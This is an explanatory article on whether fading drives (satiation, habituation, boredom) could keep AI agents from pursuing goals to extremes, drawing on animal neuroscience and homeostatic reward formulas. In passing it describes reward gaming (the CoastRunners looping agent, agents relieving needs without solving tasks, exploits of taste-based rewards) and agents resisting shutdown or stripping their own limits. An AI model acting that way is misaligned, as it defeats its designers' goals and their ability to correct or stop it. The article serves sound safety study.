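# Satiation, habituation and boredom as limits on what an AI agent pursues

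## What it means for a drive to fade, and why that might limit an agent

Satiation, habituation and boredom are ways an animal comes to pursue something less than before. Animals stop eating when full, react less to a repeated noise, and leave a task that has become dull. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have copied these effects into agents, software that acts on its own, partly to make them learn faster and partly as a safety measure. Those working on safety hope that an agent that pursues a goal less after some success would not carry any single goal to a dangerous extreme.

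A program might gather berries in a simulated field and score one point for each. Since every berry is worth as much as the first, the score gives it no reason to stop. It would score even more if it found a way to strip the whole field or break into the neighbouring one. A bird in a real field eats perhaps twenty berries, flies off to drink, rest or watch for hawks, and comes back some hours later. It gathers as skilfully as the program, but after twenty berries, another is worth little or nothing to it for a while.

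### Reward, utility and the maximizer

The berry program is an agent, i.e. a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, a designer writes a rule that hands the agent a number at each step. This number is the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

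return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite at any steady rate of reward, but it does not supply a point at which the agent has enough. With γ at 0.9, an agent that gathers one berry per step forever has a return of 10, and an agent that gathers ten per step has a return of 100.

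Decision theorists use a more general notion, the utility function, which gives each outcome a number. An agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility or return, however much it already has, while a satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no realistic training produces an agent that maximizes return, because limited models, finite data and limited computing power each leave some error. The maximizer that textbooks commonly describe as the product of reinforcement learning is therefore an idealization. A trained agent may pursue a goal less hard than its reward favours, and its pursuit may not fade even if the designer wrote a reward that does.

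### Goodhart's law

Designers usually use a reward as a proxy for a goal that is harder to write down. An agent that optimizes the reward hard enough will increase it in ways that don't serve that goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which began as an observation about monetary policy. Maier and colleagues give the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Their example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which points were meant to encourage good racing. An agent that learned to collect points looped endlessly through the checkpoints and did not finish the race.

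The law can be explained in terms of a measure M, the real goal G, and the gap between them, ξ = M − G. Optimization selects whatever scores highest on M, and a very high M can come from either a high G or a large ξ. If very large gaps are rarer than very large values of G, the top scorers are still mostly good. If very large gaps are more common, the top scores come mostly from the gap, and beyond some point G tends to fall as M rises. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues judge that general-purpose AI belongs to the second case, reasoning that the gap can grow through any of the many things a measure leaves out.

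They conclude that AI development needs a limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they suggest stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent. A fading drive would instead limit what the agent gains by continuing. That limit would still be hard to set, because whoever chooses the level at which the drive fades has to keep it below an unknown breaking point.

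### Four ways to fade

Researchers use "satiation", "habituation" and "boredom" loosely, and economists add a fourth idea, diminishing returns. The four differ in what weakens a pursuit and, more usefully, in what restores it.

| Kind of fading | What weakens the pursuit | What restores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Meeting the need | The need grows back | A full bird stops eating and is hungry again by evening |
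| Habituation | Repetition of the same stimulus, whether or not it met any need | A rest from the stimulus, or a change in it | A scarecrow stops frightening the bird until the farmer moves it |
| Boredom | Little information or value from the activity, compared with the alternatives | The activity yields more again, or the alternatives get worse | The bird leaves a nearly bare bush for a fuller one |
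| Diminishing returns | Having a lot of the good already | Losing or using up some of it | A tenth store of seeds adds less to the bird's chances in winter than the second did |

Satiation is the only one of the four that requires a need, which is the distance between some internal quantity and its set point, the level to be maintained. The drive, written D, is the push that unmet needs exert on behaviour, and it is zero when there are none. In the simplest case, D equals the distance. With a set point of 20 berries and 15 in the stomach, D is 5. Five more berries bring it to 0, and a sixth would raise it to 1, because an excess is also a distance from the set point. Satiation limits the rate of consumption but not the lifetime total. A bird that eats 20 berries a day, for example, eats 7,300 in a year.

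Habituation needs no set point, which makes it a doubtful safety device in some cases. An agent becomes more moderate as it reacts less to repeated berries, but it becomes more dangerous if its reactions to repeated warnings also weaken. A designer would have to choose which responses may weaken.

Boredom depends on a comparison, so the same activity can be boring in one setting and absorbing in another. A bored agent also shifts its effort to something else, whereas a sated agent may rest. This is why people who want agents to learn more are interested in boredom. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018), researchers at the company Araya reported that agents with a boredom mechanism consistently beat other curious agents at learning a model of their world. Boredom makes such an agent more active, and whether it also makes the agent safer depends on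 what the agent does next.

A drive for information can even grow stronger when it is satisfied. *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (Zuckerman Institute, 2026) describes work in which the neuroscientists Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir analysed the choices of 5,831 volunteers, who could either wait for the answer to a trivia question or skip it. The researchers measured curiosity by how long people were willing to wait. A satisfying answer made people more curious about later questions than a dissatisfying one did, but only on related topics. An answer may well settle the question that prompted it, but a designer would be wrong to expect curiosity to subside once satisfied, as hunger does.

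Diminishing returns is the weakest of the four limits. Each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, but the total may still grow indefinitely. If the utility of berries is their logarithm to base 2, a thousand berries are worth about 10 and a million about 20, and every further doubling adds exactly 1. Such an agent is easily drawn to other goals, but if it has none, it never stops. With a bounded utility function, by contrast, no action can raise utility above a fixed value. The effect of a meal also wears off with time, whereas an untouched stockpile stays the same size, so the agent remains relatively indifferent to adding to it.

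### The safety hypothesis

Suppose each of an agent's drives fades at a level the agent can reach by ordinary means. Once a drive has faded, extreme measures to satisfy it bring no further gain. Seizing a neighbour's field, or disabling the switch that lets its owner turn it off, would still take effort and might set back the agent's other needs, so it has no reason to do either. It turns to whichever need is now largest, or does nothing.

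The main attraction of this form of the hypothesis is that it does not require the designer to have specified the goal correctly. Under Goodhart's law, a slightly wrong measure does most of its damage when an agent optimizes it to an extreme. An agent that stops pursuing a slightly wrong goal early should therefore do limited harm, and people have time to notice the error.

A drive that fades also leaves room for other aims. Engineers who want an agent to serve two goals usually multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add the results. Suppose a berry is worth one point and takes a minute to find, while a sip of water is worth one point and takes two minutes. An agent that maximizes the sum gathers berries and never drinks, because berries yield more points per minute. Adjusting the weights can make the agent drink and never eat, but it will not make the agent alternate. If the value of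 a berry falls to zero at the twentieth, water becomes the better choice at that point, without any change to the weights.

Fading drives limit an agent only if every drive fades. If one does not, the agent becomes a maximizer again and can give that drive all the effort the satisfied ones no longer need. A set point that the agent cannot reach has the same effect. Foresight is also a problem, since an agent that expects to be hungry tomorrow can gain today by building and guarding a store. A satiation signal is also a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) relieved their needs without solving their task.

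### Proponents and critics

Several researchers have proposed limits of this general kind. Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher with a background in neuroscience, favours rewards that shrink as the agent succeeds. Roland Pihlakas has argued since 2017 for agents with several needs, each with its own set point. He brings this work together in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Homeostasis is the biological term for keeping internal quantities near their set points. Pihlakas's *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024) adds simulated test environments in which some goals are bounded in this way.

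The neuroscientist Anthony Zador focuses more on how behaviour is controlled than on how drives fade. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), he argues that AI safety should learn from the way a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. In an interview with Paul Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), he called the weighted sum of goals brittle and said animals offer a better model, because a hungry animal puts its hunger on hold when a predator appears. He conceded that nobody yet knows how biology manages this or how to do it in a machine.

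Critics raise two objections. One is that optimization will remove the limit, either during training or later, when a capable agent changes its own code or builds a successor without it. The other is that fading drives will make an agent erratic, so that it drops important work half done. Andreas Elpidorou's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* (Scientific American, 2020) considers the extreme case, in which an agent turns self-destructive or even sadistic. Supporters grant part of the second objection. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) recommends "goal fatigue", in which an agent gradually loses its ability to suppress rival goals, even while making progress on an important one. No goal then lasts indefinitely, but the agent switches goals more often, sometimes from a higher priority to a lower one.

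The best-known doubters are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, an online supplement to the book, considers whether an AI bent on making tiny titanium cubes would eventually tire of them. It answers that an AI will not feel boredom by default, and that if it did, different things would bore it. Another supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, disputes the related idea that any sufficiently capable mind would come to value novelty. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues similarly that an efficient maximizer searches for better methods while searching is worthwhile, and otherwise repeats the best method it has found. These arguments count against expecting boredom to emerge on its own as machines grow more intelligent. They have much less force against a drive that engineers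 build in on purpose, unless optimization would later remove it.

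## Satiety, habituation and boredom in animals and people

When a bird stops eating, most of the berries in its stomach are undigested and little of their sugar has reached its blood, so whatever ended the meal must work faster than digestion. Physiologists have long suspected that animals stop eating based partly on a prediction of what the food will do for them. Since 2015, they have been able to record something like that prediction in the brains of mice.

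### How hunger falls before digestion begins

The recordings come from AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. They are named after agouti-related protein, one of the substances they release. They fire more when an animal is short of energy. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and a mouse that loses them stops eating. For years researchers thought these neurons tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood and became less active gradually as a meal took effect.

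Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this account by recording from the neurons in awake mice. They gave the cells a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. When a mouse that had fasted overnight received a pellet of ordinary chow, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes, mostly in the first half-minute. On average, 96% of the drop occurred before the mouse took a bite.

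A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet had no such effect, and neither did chow if the mouse had already eaten. Peanut butter, which mice prefer to chow, caused a 54% drop in hungry mice and a 24% drop even in well-fed ones.

The fall also depended on whether the mouse could expect to eat. Peanut butter that the mouse could see and smell but not reach lowered the signal by 39%. When the researchers hid the peanut butter under the cage, so that the mouse could only smell it, the signal fell by 12% and returned to its starting level within eight minutes. When they gave mice chow and took it away two minutes later, the signal climbed back, but more than ten times as slowly as it had dropped. It climbed back less when they took the chow away after thirty minutes, presumably because the mice had eaten some by then.

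Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons' activity drops early by roughly the amount that the coming meal would lower it, which would let an animal that has found food stop searching and start eating. This doesn't explain why the animal keeps eating when the neurons that promote eating are least active. The drive to eat evidently outlasts the firing that produces it. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated the neurons and stopped before the mice got any food. One minute of stimulation was enough to make a mouse eat more afterwards. The effect built up over 30 to 60 minutes of stimulation, until the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight.

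A slower signal from the gut then determines whether the early drop lasts. Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017), in *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity*, found that the sight and smell of food lower the neurons' activity only briefly unless calories follow. Nutrients keep it low in proportion to the calories the animal has obtained, and injected gut hormones have the same effect. The animals also learned to link a food with its calories, so after a single experience of those calories, the sight or smell of the food was enough to lower the neurons' activity.

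Research published in 2026 supports the division between fast and slow signals and shows that little of satiation comes from the blood. In *AgRP neuron activity predicts and tracks the glycemic response to oral glucose*, researchers injected glucose into the abdomen of five mice, bypassing the mouth and gut. The anticipatory drop in AgRP neuron activity disappeared, and the later drop was small compared with the effect of glucose taken by mouth. Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, recorded single cells in a region that receives signals from the stomach and intestines. When they put food straight into the stomach, most of the cells became steadily more active over many minutes, which fits the usual account of a filling stomach. When mice ate the same food by mouth, the slow rise disappeared, and most of the cells responded within seconds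 to food touching the mouth.

Satiety in people also seems to depend on the mouth. According to *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, tube-fed patients say they need to chew food before their hunger fully goes away, even if they never swallow it. Other cells combine several of these signals. Röhrdanz, Wulff and Balueva (2025), in *Deep mining in the dorsal raphe*, describe a newly identified group of neurons that respond to the mere presence of food, signals from the gut and hormones, and that reduce meal size when active.

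The mouse gives a designer a more complicated model than a single number D that falls as berries go in. It has a fast signal that estimates how much a meal will reduce the need, and a slow signal that measures how much it did and corrects the estimate. An agent with only the slow signal would keep gathering long after it had enough, because the measurement would arrive late. If it had only the fast signal, it would lose interest when it saw a berry bush, or even a photograph of one.

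### Tiring of one food at a time

A person who has eaten enough potato may still want pudding. Barbara Rolls, Edmund Rolls and their colleagues at Oxford began studying this effect after recording from neurons in the hypothalamus of monkeys. Once a monkey had eaten its fill of one food, the neurons responded less to that food but still responded to other foods, which the monkey also still accepted.

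In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) asked 32 students to taste eight foods and rate each from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student then ate one of the foods for lunch until satisfied, and rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the average rating had dropped by 0.97 for the food eaten and by 0.27 for the other foods. The gap was nearly as large after twenty minutes. Only roast beef stayed pleasant to the students who had just filled up on it.

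In a second experiment, 24 students ate a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers, followed by an unexpected second course. Students who got the same food again ate about 1,400 kilojoules of it, while those who got the other food ate about 2,900. Students tended to eat more of a food in the second course if their liking for it had dropped less during the first.

Little digestion can happen in two minutes, so the taste, smell and texture of the food must cause much of the effect. In related experiments, drinking a low-calorie orange drink made it less pleasant but hardly affected the appeal of a meat-flavoured soup. Despite its name, sensory-specific satiety is therefore closer to habituation than to satiation, because it can follow repetition without any need being met. Researchers have not settled the matter. *Sensory specific satiety* cites work with amnesic patients, who show the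 effect over several meals even though they do not remember eating. That suggests an automatic process, but beliefs about a food may also play some part.

Rolls and colleagues thought sensory-specific satiety helps animals and people eat a range of nutrients. They also saw the drawback that people eat more when a meal is varied. *Sensory specific satiety* describes an experiment in which participants ate 60% more in a four-course meal than in a single-course meal.

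This is a problem for anyone hoping to restrain an agent with fading drives. A separate limit on each good does not limit the total, and the more kinds of good there are, the weaker the restraint. An agent that tires of blackberries, then of raspberries, then of currants may still pick every berry in the field. The students eventually stopped eating because they also had a general limit, set by the stomach and the slower calorie signals, which applied to every food at once.

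### A new need and an old aversion

A drive that has faded comes back when the need behind it grows. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed that this can happen abruptly and make an animal act very differently from how it has before.

The experiment used twelve rats. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever preceded a squirt of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

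The researchers then injected a diuretic and a hormone that together produce the bodily signals of severe salt shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their feed, so these animals had never been in that state. The next day the salt lever appeared again, with no salt. On its first appearance the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Until then, the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution in the meantime.

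Many models of learning store a value for each cue and adjust it after each outcome. On such a model the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted the salt and found it good. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain remembers what the lever predicts, a very salty taste, and works out afresh what that is worth to the body in its present state. In the model they use, the immediate value of a cue depends on

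r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rats learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stands. Suppose r is −2 and a salt shortage raises κ to 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, the sum becomes +2, and no new learning has taken place.

Brain tissue from other rats fitted this account. In the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, a protein that marks recently active neurons rose most when rats that were short of salt encountered the salt lever, and rose less with the shortage alone.

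This finding may not generalize far, for two reasons. First, earlier experimenters had found that salt-starved rats do not go back to an action that once produced salt until they have tasted salt while deprived, so the instant reversal may require a distinctive cue that itself becomes attractive. Second, salt may be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats fired below their resting rate when the animals tasted salt normally, and above it when they were short of salt. The researchers knew of no other food that changes from a punishment to a reward depending on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* points out that milder shifts are common. For example, thirst makes water more rewarding, and being cold makes warmth more rewarding.

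Anyone who had watched fifty trials would have had good evidence for predicting that the rats would avoid the salt lever on the next one. An artificial agent whose preferences depend on its needs could surprise its testers in the same way. If they test it only while its needs are nearly met, they learn little about what it will do when a need grows larger than it was in any test.

### What repetition does to a response

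Research on habituation goes back to 1887, according to *Habituation to pain*. In 1966, Richard Thompson and William Spencer drew up the list of features that most researchers use, and Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009. They define habituation as a decline in response that is caused by repeated stimulation, not by tired muscles or dulled senses. The main features are easiest to see in a bird that feeds near a gas cannon, which farmers use to scare birds with loud bangs.

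| Feature | What the bird does |
|---|---|
| Decline to a plateau | It flies off at the first bang, hops at the tenth and barely looks up at the fiftieth |
| Spontaneous recovery | After a quiet night it flies off again |
| Faster decline with practice | By the fifth day it settles after only a few bangs |
| Effect of frequency | It stops reacting sooner to bangs every minute than to bangs every hour, and also recovers sooner |
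| Effect of intensity | It soon ignores a distant pop but may never ignore a blast beside its head |
| Generalization | It also reacts less to a similar cannon in the next field |
| Dishabituation | A dog bursts out of the hedge, and the next bang makes the bird fly off again |

Dishabituation is the best evidence that habituation is a kind of learning. If the bird had stopped reacting to the bangs because its wings were tired or its hearing was dulled, the dog would not have made it react to the next one. Biologists have looked for the same features of habituation in very simple organisms. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* describes them in an insect at a stage when it can do little but wriggle, and *Learning in Plants* describes them in the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when touched.

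Habituation can also depend on the setting. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that some animals learn to ignore a stimulus in the setting where it was repeated, so the response can return in a new one. An AI agent that habituated this way might stop responding to a stimulus during testing, then respond to it again when first deployed.

Animals can also habituate to rewards, and this kind of habituation would restrain an agent's pursuit of a goal. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* uses the standard features of habituation to predict how animals will work for food. A rat pressing a lever should slow down within a session, start fast again the next day, and slow down more if food comes every 10 seconds than if it comes every 100.

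Repetition can strengthen a response as well as weaken it. Philip Groves and Richard Thompson proposed in 1970 that a repeated stimulus sets off two processes at once. Habituation occurs in the direct pathway from stimulus to response, while sensitization is a rise in the animal's general arousal that makes it readier to respond to anything. The observed response is their combined effect. A weak stimulus causes little arousal, so the response declines. With a strong stimulus the response often grows over the first few repetitions before it falls, and sometimes it stays high.

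Michael Davis showed in 1974 that rats hearing the same startling tone again and again jumped less and less if their chamber had quiet background noise, but more and more if the noise was louder.

This pattern suits warnings reasonably well, because an animal keeps reacting to violent ones. *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, a set of guidelines for laboratory animals published in 2026, cautions that animals will not get used to extreme treatment however often it happens. But mild, frequent warnings fade fastest, and a supervisor is likely to send that kind most often. The pattern suits rewards less well. An agent that habituated as animals do would lose interest quickly in small rewards and slowly, if at all, in very large ones, which are the most likely to justify extreme measures. An engineer could leave sensitization out, but would then no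 longer be copying an arrangement that evolution has tested.

### Boredom as a signal to look elsewhere

Many psychologists now think the unpleasantness of boredom is useful because it pushes people away from activities they have little left to learn from.

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested this idea on students at Princeton. In the first of three experiments, 25 students tried to guess the next number, from 0 to 100, that a virtual machine would produce. They earned more points for closer guesses and rated their boredom as they went. In some games the numbers clustered around an average, so students could learn to guess better. In others the numbers were completely random, so there was nothing to learn. In the rest, the machine showed the number before the student guessed, which made a perfect score easy.

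The students found the games that displayed the number most boring, followed by the random games and then the learnable ones. Boredom was also higher in games where the guesses improved less, although improvement accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the averaged ratings.

The second experiment gave students a button that ended the current game and started another. A game could last a hundred rounds, the session lasted about fifty minutes whatever the students did, and points counted towards a bonus of up to $7. Games that displayed the number were easy and paid best, but no student played one to the end. The students gave up points to get out of them, and stayed longest in the learnable games. The samples were small, and the paper reports twenty participants but gives statistics that imply 24, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

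In the third experiment, forty students spent twenty minutes choosing between two slot machines on a screen. Some expected to watch an entertaining video afterwards, and others expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. The students expecting the video rated the same game as more boring than those expecting the word count did. Students who were more bored also tried the less familiar machine more often, but only in games long enough for what they learned to be useful. This last result is a correlation, so it does not establish that boredom caused the exploring.

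Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a formal theory in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*. An opportunity cost is the value of what one gives up by continuing a task. In the theory, boredom is a running estimate of the value of exploring the world instead, and mental fatigue is an estimate of the value of pausing to think over past experience. On this view, neither feeling means that a mental resource has run low. Suppose a task earns 5 points a minute and exploring would improve future earnings by the equivalent of 3 points a minute. A person should stay with the task. If the value of exploring rises to 6, the person should leave, even though the task still earns 5.

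The evidence for the theory in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* and similar theories is mixed. When other experimenters raised the pay for an alternative task, people's ratings of the current task and their performance on it didn't change. A more enjoyable alternative made the current task seem more boring and effortful, but people worked just as quickly and accurately. Danckert and Gopal note that few experiments have directly tested an older theory, by the sociologist Orrin Klapp, that both too little and too much information cause boredom.

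Brain imaging has so far done little to help decide between these theories. James Danckert and Colleen Merrifield (2018) scanned people during a dull film of two men hanging up laundry. They saw activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions also active when people rest or daydream. Activity in the anterior insula, which helps direct attention to what matters at the moment, moved in the opposite direction. This pattern looks like a failure to engage with the film. The same network was active at rest, so the result does not identify a boredom centre, and scans of this kind cannot show whether the activity produces the urge to do something else. *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* only proposes a different link between boredom and the insula, through the perception of signals from inside the body.

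Bored people sometimes choose an unpleasant experience over having nothing to do. Timothy Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues (2014) left people alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. The participants had tried the shock beforehand, and the analysis covered only those who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

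Curiosity may explain some of those shocks, since the experiment did not compare bored people with occupied ones. Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021) made that comparison and measured harm to others. In experiments with about 4,000 people in total, inducing boredom made people more likely to reduce other participants' pay for no gain, or to operate a machine they believed would kill worms. Boredom had this effect on people in general when they had no alternative, but only on those with sadistic tendencies when they had several other things to do.

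Designers who want to use boredom as a limit therefore also have to keep supplying harmless activities for the agent to turn to, because each new one can become boring too.

### How these limits fail

More than a billion people live with obesity, so satiation does not reliably stop people from overeating. This is partly because surroundings have changed. A strong appetite for rich food helped animals survive where food was scarce, and *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling* suggests that the circuits behind that appetite encourage overeating where rich food is always available.

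Overeating may also alter the signals that ought to stop it. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports that obesity makes hunger neurons in mice less responsive to fat, and that the change persists. But not all the signals weaken. *Obesity dysregulates feeding-evoked response dynamics in hypothalamic satiety neurons* (2025) reports that in mice on normal chow, a group of neurons that promote satiation hardly responded at the start of a meal and responded strongly towards the end. In five mice on a high-fat diet, these neurons responded strongly from the start, and the mice stopped eating sooner. *Savoring Satiety* (2025) reports that most studies have found sensory-specific satiety neither weaker nor stronger in people with obesity. Obesity probably involves several faults, and biologists have not yet found a single one that explains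 it.

Doctors can now push some of these signals the other way with weight-loss drugs that imitate gut hormones. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that these drugs quickly quieten AgRP neurons in mice. In *Brainstem GLP-1 neurons modulate physiological satiation and drive sustained weight loss*, Jiang, Skoug and colleagues (2026) identified cells that determine how much a mouse eats at a meal, and keeping those cells active caused lasting weight loss in obese mice. The point at which an animal has had enough is therefore a physical quantity that outside influences can move in either direction.

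Addictive drugs move it in the harmful direction. They act on the circuits that normally respond to food, water and sex, producing what *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes as "a false signal of a fitness benefit". They don't reduce any need, so they don't produce satiation in the ordinary sense. In 1993, Berridge and a different Robinson from the one in the salt experiment proposed that repeated drug use also makes the brain more reactive to anything associated with the drug, so craving can grow while pleasure stays the same or declines. Berridge and his co-author on the salt experiment see the salt lever result as support for this theory. They reason that if a change of bodily state can make a disgusting cue attractive, a similar change could make an already pleasant one overwhelming. This is an argument by analogy, since they gave their rats no addictive drug.

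Tolerance is a stranger failure because it is itself a kind of fading, yet it increases consumption. The body responds less to each successive dose of a drug, so the user takes more to get the same effect. In the berry example, an agent with a set point of 20 and an empty stomach eats 20 berries if each one reduces the need by 1. If repetition halves the effect of each berry but leaves the set point alone, the agent eats 40. Fading limits consumption only if it weakens the drive, and tolerance weakens only the satisfaction.

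Tolerance can also drop suddenly when the surroundings change. Shepard Siegel and colleagues (1982) gave rats gradually increasing doses of heroin and then one very large dose. The large dose killed about a third of the rats that received it in the room where they had received the earlier doses, and about two thirds of those that received it in an unfamiliar room. It killed nearly all of the rats that had never had heroin before. Part of the protection was tied to the place, like the habituation that Dissegna and colleagues describe.

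These failures are less surprising given what each mechanism does for the animal. Satiation keeps it from spending effort and taking risks for food it cannot use yet. Sensory-specific satiety varies its diet. Habituation, on the usual explanation, saves the time and energy it would otherwise spend on harmless events, and boredom moves it on to places where it can still learn something. These mechanisms serve the animal itself, under conditions like those its ancestors lived in.

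Satiety, habituation and boredom did not evolve to keep a powerful agent safe for others, and in some animals a full stomach may do little to limit how much food they take. When food returns after a period without it, a Siberian hamster does not eat much more than usual, but it carries far more back to its burrow, and how much it hoards has little to do with how much it can eat. Zebras can graze fairly near a lion that has just fed, but they would be much less safe if lions learned to store meat.

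## Rewards that depend on the agent's needs and past rewards

A designer who wants an agent to stop gathering berries once it has enough can make the reward for each berry depend on how hungry the agent is. The psychologist Clark Hull argued in 1943 that animals find an outcome rewarding because it reduces a drive. Keramati and Gutkin turned this idea into a formula that a reinforcement learning agent can use in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), and developed it further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They wanted to explain animal behavior, but a designer can also use the formula to calculate how much a sated agent could still gain.

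### Reward as relief

Let h be the agent's need, with a minus sign if the internal quantity lies above its set point. The drive D(h) grows as h moves away from zero in either direction. The homeostatic reward at each step is the fall in the drive:

rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Suppose D = h², the agent starts with a need of 0.8, and each portion of berries reduces the need by 0.2.

| Portion | Need before | Need after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
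|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The agent does best to stop after four portions. The rewards shrink with each portion because the drive is the square of the need. If the drive were the size of the need, each of the first four portions would earn 0.2 and the fifth would earn −0.2.

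Squaring also makes the agent averse to risk. Two portions for certain earn 0.48, while a coin toss between four portions and none earns 0.32 on average. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, agents learned to prefer a compartment with a steady supply of food to one with the same average supply but more variation.

An agent with several needs has to combine them into one drive, such as the straight-line distance from the set point. With a hunger of 3 and no thirst, a meal that ends the hunger then earns a reward of 3. With a thirst of 4 as well, the same meal only reduces the drive from 5 to 4, so it earns 1. Keramati and Gutkin chose a formula with this property because thirsty animals work less for food. But such a formula could lead an agent to neglect needs that it can meet. If the thirst were 400 and nothing could quench it, the meal would earn about 0.01, which might not justify the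 effort of eating. Adding up the squared needs instead avoids this problem, because the meal then earns 9 however thirsty the agent is.

### A ceiling on the return

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. Over three steps, the return without discounting is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

D₁ and D₂ each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. However many steps there are, only the first and last drives remain, and since a drive is never below zero, the return cannot exceed D₀. In the example, the first four rewards add up to 0.64, the entire starting drive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* says that an agent cannot collect more relief than it lacked at the start.

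With discounting, the terms no longer cancel exactly:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃

Everything subtracted from D₀ is zero or more, so the return still can't exceed D₀. With γ at 0.9, the four portions give a return of about 0.59. The program that scores a point for every berry has no such limit, because it can always raise its return by gathering faster.

An agent at its set point starts with a drive of zero, so the most reward it can expect from continuing to run is zero. If shutdown is also valued at zero, the agent has nothing to gain by resisting it, although a hungry agent still has something to gain.

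The ceiling depends on three conditions that a designer could easily break. First, the agent must lose reward when a need grows back. An agent that keeps dropping a key and picking it up gains nothing if the drop raises the drive as much as the pick-up lowers it. If the designer rewards relief but doesn't penalize the return of the need, the agent gains reward each time it repeats the cycle.

Second, the reward must reflect the actual change in the need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal computes its reward from the taste of food, long before digestion. This would explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but ignored a key that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Suppose a sweetener tastes like a portion of berries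 but leaves the need at 0.8. Each mouthful then earns 0.28, and the agent can keep collecting that reward as long as it mistakes the taste for nourishment.

Third, every term in the reward must depend on the drive. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus, T, for very tasty food. If T is 0.08 in the berry example, the fifth portion gives a reward of 0.04 instead of −0.04, and the agent stops only after five. The bonus raises the effective set point by T divided by twice the portion size, so smaller portions lead to a larger overshoot. The agent also receives the bonus every time it eats, so its total reward can grow without limit over many days. Adding a few points for completing a task to a homeostatic reward causes the same problem.

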